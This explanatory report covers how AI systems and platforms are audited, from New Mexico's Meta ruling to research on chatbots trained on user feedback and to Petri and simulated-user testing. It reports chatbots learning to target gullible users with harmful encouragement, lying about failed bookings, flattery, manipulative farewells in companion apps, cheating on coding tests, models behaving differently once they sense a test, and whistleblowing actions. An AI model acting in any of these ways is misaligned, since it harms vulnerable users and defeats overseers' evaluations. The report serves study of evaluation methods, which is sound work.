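Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase of the case without a jury in May 2026. On 6 August he issued a written ruling that Meta had created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. His 79 findings of fact draw on evidence from both trials, but none cites the decoy accounts.

To decide whether Meta's software connects adults with children, the judge relied mainly on the company's own documents and on testimony from a former senior engineer, Arturo Bejar. In internal tests in June 2019, Meta found that users who followed minors' accounts would receive recommendations for similar accounts, as well as photos of teenagers. Much like the Snap decoy, these tests examined how a recommender extends a connection that someone has already made. But Meta's finding was explicitly about users who had followed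 minors first, so nobody could undermine it by pointing out that they had done so.

The same 2019 document reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. This figure is probably better evidence of real danger than a decoy's feed, because it concerns accounts that Meta itself had identified as groomers. Measuring amplification would also require a baseline, such as the share of teenagers among the people Instagram recommended to other adults, but the judge quoted none alongside it.

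He also cited an October 2020 chat in which a Meta employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of "violating adult/minor connections". A remark in a chat is weaker evidence than a documented test. The percentage also doesn't show that the feature was especially likely to create harmful connections, because it could have produced 80% of all new connections too.

None of these figures measures how many children in New Mexico had such contact. For that, the state called Jennifer O'Brien, an expert on child sexual abuse, who estimated that 70,784 children in the state had experienced technology-facilitated sexual abuse in 2023, though her estimate was not specific to Meta. Meta publishes reports on how common violations of its rules are, but another expert, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that these measure the company's "own ability to detect problems", not how common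 the problems really are. The judge found that the reports did not adequately inform the public of the risks to young users.

Much of the ruling concerned depression, anxiety, lost sleep and disruption in schools, none of which a decoy account can measure. Meta's experts argued that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. The judge preferred the state's experts, who had considered a wider range of evidence.

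### The order and the appeal

The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, on top of the jury's penalty. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that $420 million of the fund is for treatment and $90 million is for screening and assessment. The order also requires platform changes, including monthly limits on teenagers' use, tighter controls on adults' contact with minors and safeguards for AI chatbots. It will last five years, according to The Jerusalem Post.

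Meta said it would appeal. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports a much larger judgment in a separate New Mexico case about the company's statements on data privacy. That judgment is unrelated to the decoy accounts.

### Records that would settle the order of events

A single log entry could resolve the dispute over account E. The state illustrated its description of the decoy with screenshots but did not provide a timestamped list of every action. Snap gave its own version without quoting any server record.

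A useful log would record each search, profile visit, friend request, acceptance and change of settings, with the time to the second. It would also record what was on the screen just before each action. Otherwise, it might show that Heather added an account at 10:05 but not whether Snapchat had recommended it at 10:04. A continuous screen recording would capture this. Investigators could deposit a copy with a third party each day to help rebut any later claim that they had edited it.

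The platform's records are a valuable check on the investigators' log. In the 2025 TikTok replication, for example, the bots logged likes and follows that were missing from TikTok's data. In a lawsuit, each side can ask the other for its records, and some regulators can demand them without suing.

A log records what investigators did, but not why they did it or how many other decoys they tried. If one decoy in 20 would receive alarming suggestions by chance, investigators who ran 20 would have a 64% chance of finding at least one such case (1 − 0.95²⁰), and could then describe only that one. A protocol written in advance guards against this by fixing the number of accounts, their usernames and ages, the searches they make, the requests they accept and the day the test ends. Undercover conversations are hard to script, but the protocol can set rules for replies and require investigators to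 note every departure from them.

Even a perfect log of Heather's actions could not show what Snapchat would have suggested if she had done nothing. That requires matched accounts, a version of the control accounts in the Google experiments, with the same age, location and starting date, and a neutral username:

| Account | What it does | What its suggestions would show |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Makes no searches, sends no requests and accepts none | What reaches a child who makes no move |
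| Accepting | Makes no searches and sends no requests, but accepts those it receives | What follows when strangers move first |
| Ordinary friend | Sends one request, to a consenting volunteer | The effect of having any friend |
| Risky friend | Sends one request, to an account like account E | The added effect of that kind of friend, compared with the volunteer |

An auditor would need several accounts of each kind, assigned at random, because one silent account might escape suggestions like Heather's by chance. If the silent accounts also received dozens of them, who added account E would matter little. If only the accounts with a risky friend received them, the state could no longer claim that Snapchat makes such suggestions to a child who does nothing, but it could still claim that one risky friend is enough to trigger them.

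## Chatbots trained on user approval: behaviour that only some users see

Snap objected that New Mexico's decoy had done too much. An audit can also fail because the tester does nothing that would trigger the behaviour. If a chatbot gives harmful advice only to certain people and no test persona resembles them, the auditor will record good advice in every conversation.

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a reward signal scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. Traditionally, paid annotators supplied the judgements behind the scores, but users can supply them too, by clicking a thumbs-up, adding a heart or coming back the next day. A model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, but it can get a good deal of information about a user from their messages and any notes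 the chatbot keeps about them.

### When singling people out pays

In an invented example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a risky plan. Twenty reward encouragement and 980 reward candid advice. Eighteen of the 20 mention that they always trust the chatbot, and so do 10 of the 980. So 18 of the 28 people who mention it (64%) reward encouragement.

Let p be the probability, given what the model can read, that a user rewards encouragement. Let g be the reward gained by encouraging such a user, and l the reward lost by encouraging anyone else. Encouragement pays on average when

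p × g > (1 − p) × l, or p > l / (g + l)

If g and l are equal, the threshold is 50%. The highest-scoring policy is to encourage the 28 users and give the other 972 candid advice. If a tester's persona never mentions trusting the chatbot, the chatbot will always treat the tester like one of the 972.

### The experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training produces such policies. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Another model, usually Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rated each reply on a scale of 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.

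| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or table, but the booking tool fails | Claim to have booked it, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

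The chatbot was a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the researchers sampled 160 conversations per environment and treated the ten with the highest ratings as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down. They updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of comparisons between two replies. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

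In these runs every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Williams and colleagues then mixed gameable users with others in the therapy setting. The chatbot's notes described gameable users as gullible or over-dependent, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising the others appropriately.

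A note that calls someone gullible is an unusually easy cue to use, so the researchers also tried less obvious ones, with half of the users gameable. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users' favourite colour was red and the others' was blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had when the notes described gullibility. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could only tell them apart as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

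Standard tests did not reveal the problem. After therapy training with 2% gameable users, the model scored no differently than before on published tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity.

The attempted remedies also had limited success. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but the harmful behaviour declined little. The model's test scores did improve, which could have given a developer false confidence. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage people from making them, which is harder to detect.

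The researchers tested this only in the laboratory, partly because a trial with real users would have been costly and raised ethical problems. The booking tool in the experiment always failed, and a model instructed to reward harmful validation is a crude substitute for a person. The researchers argue that the risk is real if even a small minority of people give such feedback. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show how large that minority is, or whether a company's other reward signals would outweigh its influence.

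### How many personas an audit needs

Suppose that 2% of users would meet a harmful behaviour, and an auditor draws test personas at random from the same population. Each persona misses it with probability 0.98, so the probability that 100 personas all miss it is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If 2% of users are affected, the auditor needs 149 personas to bring the chance of missing the behaviour down to 5%. If affected personas see the behaviour in only three-quarters of their conversations, an audit of 100 personas with one conversation each will miss it 22% of the time. After 100 clean results, the auditor still can't rule out that nearly 3% of users are affected, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

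Some harms are much rarer than this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2025. It found severe potential for "reality distortion", for example when the chatbot confirms a delusion, in 0.076% of them. An auditor who read 100 at random would have a 93% chance of seeing no such case, and would need to read about 3,900 to reduce that chance to 5%.

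Larger samples help only if the personas include the affected kind of user. The probability of missing the behaviour is (1 − s)ⁿ, where n is the number of personas and s is the share of the auditor's personas, not of real users, that would trigger it. If s is zero, this probability is 1 for any n. For example, testing a chatbot with ten thousand articulate, self-assured personas shows no more about how it treats someone who is neither than testing it with ten would.

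An auditor who suspects that over-trusting users are at risk can make 50 of the 100 personas over-trusting. Suppose 20 of these receive harmful advice and none of the other 50 do. If over-trusting people make up 5% of real users, the estimate for the whole population is 40% of 5%, or 2%. This design finds the behaviour much more reliably, but the auditor has to guess the right trait, and hardly anyone would think to vary a persona's favourite colour. The developer can avoid guessing by checking the model's replies to the conversations used in training, but outsiders don't have those conversations, as Williams and colleagues point out.

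### When everyone sees a little of it

Later experiments suggest that targeting depends heavily on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models on versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings, with equal numbers of gameable and other users. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users less (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). In the advice and politics settings, larger models exploited these users more (0.81 and 0.72). Eleven models are too few to estimate the correlations precisely, but the opposite results across settings are a good reason not to assume that a larger model is safer.

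Most of the safety benchmarks tested did not predict which models would learn to exploit users. The exception was a sycophancy benchmark in the advice setting, where the model had to infer from the user's writing style that they wanted validation. The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several replies to the same prompt, so a model could learn only from behaviour it already produced fairly often. The original experiment used KTO to train on the extremes of a large pool of conversations, so even a rare harmful reply could influence the model.

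In real conversations, people seldom say that they want validation. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained models on simulated users whose wishes were hidden, and varied the share who wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. Among posters the forum had judged at fault, the original model told 34% that they were not in the wrong. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers in training raised that figure by 3 to 4 points.

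The models could still distinguish the two groups of posters as well as before, but they were more willing to side with any poster. Asking to be told if they were wrong hardly helped at-fault posters. Across six training runs that included validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked this and by 13 points when they made no request. When the researchers revealed the users' wishes during training, the models instead favoured validation-seekers, siding with at least 96% of them whether or not they were at fault. These models sided with other at-fault posters less often than the original model had.

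An auditor therefore needs a different test for each case. If the wish was hidden in training, almost any persona can reveal the change, but the auditor has to compare the model with the earlier one, because either could have given a single flattering answer. If the wish was visible, the auditor needs a persona who expresses it. It is unclear whether an arbitrary cue is enough to produce targeting. Zhang and colleagues tried a meaningless tag once and saw no targeting, unlike in the favourite-colour experiment. They considered the result inconclusive because that run had also developed differently in other ways.

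### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version.

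The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

Before the launch, the company had three kinds of evidence:

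- Offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly "off", though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy.

OpenAI launched the update because users' signals were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. Those signals were weak evidence of safety, since the trial measured much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. A model that had learned to win thumbs-ups by flattery would probably do well. Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a few users when most users give slightly higher ratings.

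OpenAI described a general change in the model and did not report which users it affected most, so the episode does not confirm the selective targeting seen in the laboratory. But some of the behaviours, such as fuelling anger, can appear only if a user raises a grievance, and prepared questions about maths or coding would not reveal them.

In a comparable kind of training at Meta, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, the hearts that users add to about 0.1% of its messages. In a live test with randomly assigned users, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. The increase was greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so an auditor who tested only factual questions could easily have underestimated the change. The model also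 learned to say goodbye, because people give hearts at the end of a conversation. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye to users who had shown no wish to leave.

### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

A company that measures success by how much time users spend has the opposite incentive. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, respond when a user tries to leave.

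The study used real conversations only to find out whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 with the wellness app Flourish. They also appeared in 11.8% of conversations from an earlier study in which recruited participants talked to a chatbot every day. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell.

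The researchers collected the apps' replies from their own chats. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a farewell from a prepared list. They did this 200 times on each of six apps, using new accounts or fresh conversations so that earlier chats would not affect later ones. Two of the researchers coded each reply for tactics such as guilt ("You're leaving already?"), hints that the user would miss out on something, or role-played physical restraint.

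| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five average 37.4%, and including Flourish lowers the average to 31.2%. The phrase "1,200 real farewells" in the paper's abstract could suggest that the rates come from ordinary users' chats. The rates are good evidence of what the apps do after a short, friendly conversation with a stranger, but users who have chatted with an app for months may get different replies.

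Auditors and ordinary users who close the app without saying goodbye would not see these tactics. If 12% of conversations on an app include a goodbye and 37% of the replies to those goodbyes are manipulative, about 4% of all conversations contain a manipulative reply. Heavy users probably see more of them, because longer conversations contain more farewells. The study does not show what caused the behaviour. It could come from training on continued use, the companies' instructions or the role-play characters.

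To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 participants talk to the researchers' own chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Participants who received a neutral goodbye sent an average of 0.23 further messages. The average was 3.60 when the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left. Every manipulative tactic increased the number of messages. However, the participants were leaving because the study told them to, which may have made them easier to keep in the conversation.

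### Telling adaptation from exploitation

People often want a chatbot to adapt to them. A beginner and an expert need different explanations, and someone in grief may want comfort before advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that with 500 million weekly users, no single default can suit everyone. Han and colleagues argue that ratings from users reflect their needs better than ratings from annotators who follow a company's guidelines. An auditor who gets different answers for two personas has therefore found personalisation, but has not shown that it harmed anyone.

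Continued use is equally ambiguous. *SAGE* (2026) describes eight rounds of changes to the instructions of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, meant to get more people to return the next day. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) makes the case for this aim, pointing out that people must return to benefit and that heavier use of Ash goes with greater improvement on a depression questionnaire. However, people who are already improving may be more willing to continue. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) acknowledges that a return within six hours can mean either that the assistant was useful or that it was not. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that real conversations continued more than twice as long after messages that expressed romantic interest.

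Comparing the chatbot's behaviour with what the person wanted gives better evidence. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, participants' answers indicated that they kept writing out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Of 250 participants who wrote again after a manipulative reply, about 75% repeated that they intended to leave. It is hard to argue that a chatbot that keeps such people talking is responding to their preferences. Similarly, a chatbot that sides with a person who is at fault goes against an explicit request if that person asked for honesty.

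Users' regret can also reveal harm, but it misses some of the most serious cases. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations which could distort people's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were well below average when people had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it. But ratings were still above average when people had adopted false beliefs, and most of these people expressed no regret. In such cases, an auditor has to check the beliefs against the facts and follow what happened afterwards, because the harm will not show in the users' ratings or their own accounts of the conversation.

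## Chatbots tested by simulated users: wording, history and memory

Training on user approval changes a chatbot for everyone who uses it afterwards, but a tester can also change its answers without retraining, through the model's input. That input includes the conversation, any stored notes about the user, and the developer's instructions, known as the system prompt. A tester writes some of these parts and leaves others empty, and both choices can affect the result.

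### Leading wording

A user who asks "I think this email is fine, don't you?" instead of "Is this email too blunt?" tells the model what they hope to hear. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, summarise two studies of how the way users present their views affects whether models agree. Fanous and colleagues found that models agreed more often when users gave their opinion in the original question than when they raised it after the first answer. Wang and colleagues found that models agreed more with beliefs stated in the first person ("I believe") than in the third.

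The system prompt can also influence a model's behaviour. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program in which one AI model tests another, and used it to study whistleblowing. Seven models worked as agents in fictional companies on routine tasks, such as summarising documents, and came across evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Anthropic then removed one element of the scenario at a time. In the full scenario, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 for whistleblowing on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 about 0.25. When the system prompt no longer encouraged the models to act independently, GPT-5's score fell below 0.05. Every model had its lowest or nearly its lowest score after this change.

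The tester had encouraged the models to act on their own judgement, so the original scores are poor evidence of what the same models would do with ordinary instructions. Some models tried to report harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that these models were partly following the pattern of a familiar story.

### Two weeks of conversation

Jain and colleagues tested the effect of a long conversation history. They recruited 38 students at US colleges to use the study's chatbot for about two weeks, asking it anything they would normally ask a chatbot. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in one continuous conversation, which averaged 90 queries.

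The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be at fault. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and in a check of 300, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered with no context, with a participant's whole conversation, and with a memory profile (a summary of the participant based on that conversation). The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

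| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | With the conversation | With the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini would have ranked as the least sycophantic of the five in an audit that used only new chats, but among the most sycophantic in one that used memory profiles.

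The changes are regression coefficients rather than simple averages. Strictly, they apply to the participants who were neither men nor liberals, only eight of the 38, but the team detected no significant difference for the others.

A fourth condition tested whether length alone has an effect by filling the model's input with ChatGPT-written conversations unrelated to the participant. Sycophancy rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For the first two models, the increases are close to those produced by participants' real conversations, so much of the effect may not depend on information about the participant. The Llama results are less reliable because long inputs often made it produce gibberish, and the team had to exclude 55% of the unrelated conversations and 38% of the real ones.

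ChatGPT had rewritten the Reddit posts so that any student could plausibly have asked the question, and this may have removed details that made the poster look guilty. If so, the rates in the first column are too high. The comparisons between conditions are still fair because every condition used the same ten questions.

In a second experiment, participants read explanations of policies on ten political topics and rated how closely each matched their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Giving the model their conversation history made no significant difference to the ratings on average. It did make a difference when the model had accurately inferred their politics. Each step up a five-step accuracy scale raised the rating by 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. In 48% of pairs, participants gave different ratings to the explanations with and without history. There is no baseline for this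 percentage, and two explanations without history might also have received different ratings.

### Stored memory

For three of the models, a memory profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it summarised, even though it contained only information from that conversation. One likely reason is that the researchers supplied the profile with an instruction to personalise the answer. An auditor could separate the effect of the instruction from that of the information by keeping the instruction and swapping in somebody else's profile.

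*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes a similar control. It puts the same question to a model with no profile, with the matching profile, and with the profile of a person chosen to be as different as possible. Suppose the model flatters the user in 30% of answers with no profile, 50% with the matching profile and 48% with the mismatched one. Having any profile would then account for 18 percentage points of the increase, and having the matching one for only 2.

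*OP-Bench* (2026) compared the language of chatbot replies with and without memory. With memory, models used more affirmations, intensifiers and softening phrases, whatever the user's background. But the prompt that supplied the memory also told the model to act as the user's friend, which could itself encourage agreement. To isolate the effect of memory, both conditions would need that instruction.

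People often want a chatbot to adapt to them, so *PersistBench* (2026) counts a reply as memory-induced sycophancy only if the question calls for a neutral, factual answer and a stored belief or trait improperly influences the reply. The benchmark's pairs of memories and questions were generated to provoke this failure and checked on other models and by human reviewers. Its failure rates therefore measure how models handle difficult cases, not how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

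Jain and colleagues had to build their own memory profiles because companies do not offer their chatbots' memory features through the interface that researchers use. Commercial memory features may work quite differently from these profiles. The team suggests field studies in which people ask a chatbot test questions in their own chat windows.

An auditor could combine this with the twin accounts from the Google audits by sending the same question at the same time from a long-used account and two new ones. But each question might enter the used account's memory and affect later answers, so the auditor would also need to guard against this, for example by varying the order of the questions.

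### Petri: a model that plays the user

Petri shows how much a simulated user can shape a test. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to investigate, such as whether a model encourages a user's delusion. One model, the auditor, plans a scenario and acts it out with the target, the model under test. The auditor writes the user's messages, and it can also write the target's system prompt, invent software tools for it and make up what those tools return. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy.

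If the seed instruction is vague, the auditor fills in the details, so two runs of the same test can differ in the user's story, tone and persistence. The auditor can also prefill the target's reply, writing the first words for the target to continue. It can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different message.

Rolling back makes bad behaviour much easier to find, just as running many decoys makes an alarming result more likely. An auditor that learns from its failed attempts may find bad behaviour even sooner. Searching this way is sensible for discovering whether a model can behave badly, but it does not show how often a user would see that behaviour in a single conversation.

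Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lets the tester limit the number of turns, switch off rollback and choose which model plays each role. A Petri score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows these settings. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that absolute scores depend on the share of scenarios that could provoke the behaviour, which it calls "largely arbitrary". The scores are more useful for comparing models tested on the same scenarios.

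For that comparison, Anthropic ran 181 seed instructions on each target with two different auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Three judges scored each of the 362 conversations, which gave 1,086 scores per target. Using several models makes the result less dependent on any one model's tendencies, although the three scores for each conversation are not independent observations.

### Measuring and improving realism

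Capable models increasingly generate comments suggesting that they are being tested, and they may then behave better than they would with a real user. To reduce this, Petri 2.0 added a classifier that checks the auditor's planned action at each turn and triggers a rewrite if it seems implausible. The developers also revised the seed instructions by hand. Together, these changes reduced such comments by a median of 47.3% across the Claude models tested.

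As a side effect of the changes, opportunities to misbehave came later in the conversation, among more ordinary material, and some targets missed them. Several models scored lower on taking drastic action on their own initiative, apparently because they had overlooked the opportunity rather than resisted it.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a different measure. A judge model sees one audit transcript and one real transcript, and has to decide which is the audit. The judge repeats this with many real transcripts, and

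realism win rate = pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for the real one / all pairs

If the judge could not tell them apart, the win rate would be about 50%. In five coding scenarios, each run ten times, standard Petri had a win rate of 4.6%. The rate rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

In these scenarios, the target had to fix a bug and the auditor had told it not to change the tests, but no honest solution could pass one of them. The more realistic setting did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated, which is mildly reassuring about the older, less realistic audits. But at 32.8% the judge still identified most of the audits, so the experiment does not show how the target would behave in an audit it could not recognise.

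The win rate also depends on the subject. When the researchers compared real conversations with one another, the judge tended to pick the harmful ones as tests. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate was close to zero even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the real materials raised it to only 19.3%.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) offers a way to separate two things that can help a model recognise a test, the environment and the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took tasks from its staff's own coding sessions and ran them in its test environment. Comparing these runs with the original sessions shows how much the environment helps the model recognise a test, and comparing them with invented tasks in the same environment shows how much the task does.

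In ordinary chat, the main weakness of simulated users seems to be how they behave over a whole conversation. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to improve sycophancy audits by giving the auditor a program that imitated real users' messages. The win rate for the opening message rose from 23% to 47%, but the rate for whole conversations did not improve. The judge often noticed a "clean narrative arc", in which simulated users in a crisis told their story in a neat order and tested the chatbot's reasoning step by step. A chatbot that copes well with such a user may do worse with a person who contradicts themselves and changes the subject.

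Anthropic has since passed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, dates the handover and the release of Petri 3.0 to May 2026. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software its real users have, with the real system prompt and tools, so the auditor no longer has to invent them. Meridian Labs argues that this brings the measured behaviour closer to the deployed agent's, though a model still simulates the user.

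### Simulated customers and real ones

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, makes it possible to measure what a simulated user changes. An AI agent has to alter a flight booking or a shop order within the company's rules, while a language model plays the customer. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the right state.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of customer. Both groups worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The next table compares the messages of one simulator, GPT-4o, with those of the human customers.

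| Share of the customer's messages that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Are short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Are polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switch to a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

People also gave information in pieces and complained when something went wrong. A simulator was more likely to give a name, an email address and an order number in its first message, and to politely suggest another approach when the agent failed. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. They counted these behaviours by matching words and patterns, so the percentages are approximate, but most of the gaps between people and simulators are too wide to be explained by counting errors.

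An unrealistic user can also make a test too hard. Four models trained specially to imitate people produced lower success rates than the human customers did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared people and simulators on the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. When only the model playing the customer changed, the agent's success rate went from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two developers could therefore test the same agent with different simulated customers and report results almost nine points apart.

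For the human comparison, the team ran each task five times with a simulated customer and chose three tasks at each of six success rates: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. These average 50%. Participants in the United States achieved 45.2%, which suggests that the simulation was nearly right. But on the tasks where simulated customers never succeeded, people succeeded 30.8% of the time, and on those where simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time, people managed 39.0%. The team measured the typical gap as

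calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

where i is the difficulty level and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. The result was 15.1 points, about three times the difference between the two averages, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel.

Part of this gap may be due to chance in how the tasks were selected. A task on which the agent succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing in all five runs and entering the 0% group. If the team had repeated those tasks with the same simulated customer, some would probably have succeeded. A new set of simulated runs would show how much of the 15.1-point gap remains.

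The simulation was also a better substitute for some people than for others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among speakers aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A developer who relied on one simulated customer would not see this gap.

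Simulated customers can also lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24.5% of those with people. Human customers caused 62.2% of the failures in their conversations, for example through misunderstandings.

The human results are not a perfect standard either. The participants were playing a role, and they may misread a card about an imaginary order and make mistakes that a customer with a real order would not. The automatic check is also strict. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures. A gap between simulated and human success rates therefore partly reflects how exactly each group follows the script.

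Telling a simulator to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the error for some badly represented groups by limiting the simulator's politeness. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of its behaviours became more humanlike, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

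### Replaying real conversations

An auditor can use real users' conversations instead of inventing a user. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI uses the share of replies with each kind to forecast how common it will be after release.

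The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and compared its forecasts with what happened after three releases. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. On the kinds of misbehaviour where the two methods could be compared, replay was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%.

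For GPT-5.4, the latest release in the study, replay was no more accurate overall than simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simpler forecast was more accurate for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. But replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half. Developers most need to know about those cases, but nobody can tell in advance which they will be.

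The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in conversations that real users had held with GPT-5.4. This showed that most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Using conversations with an older model therefore caused less error than imitating the product's tools badly.

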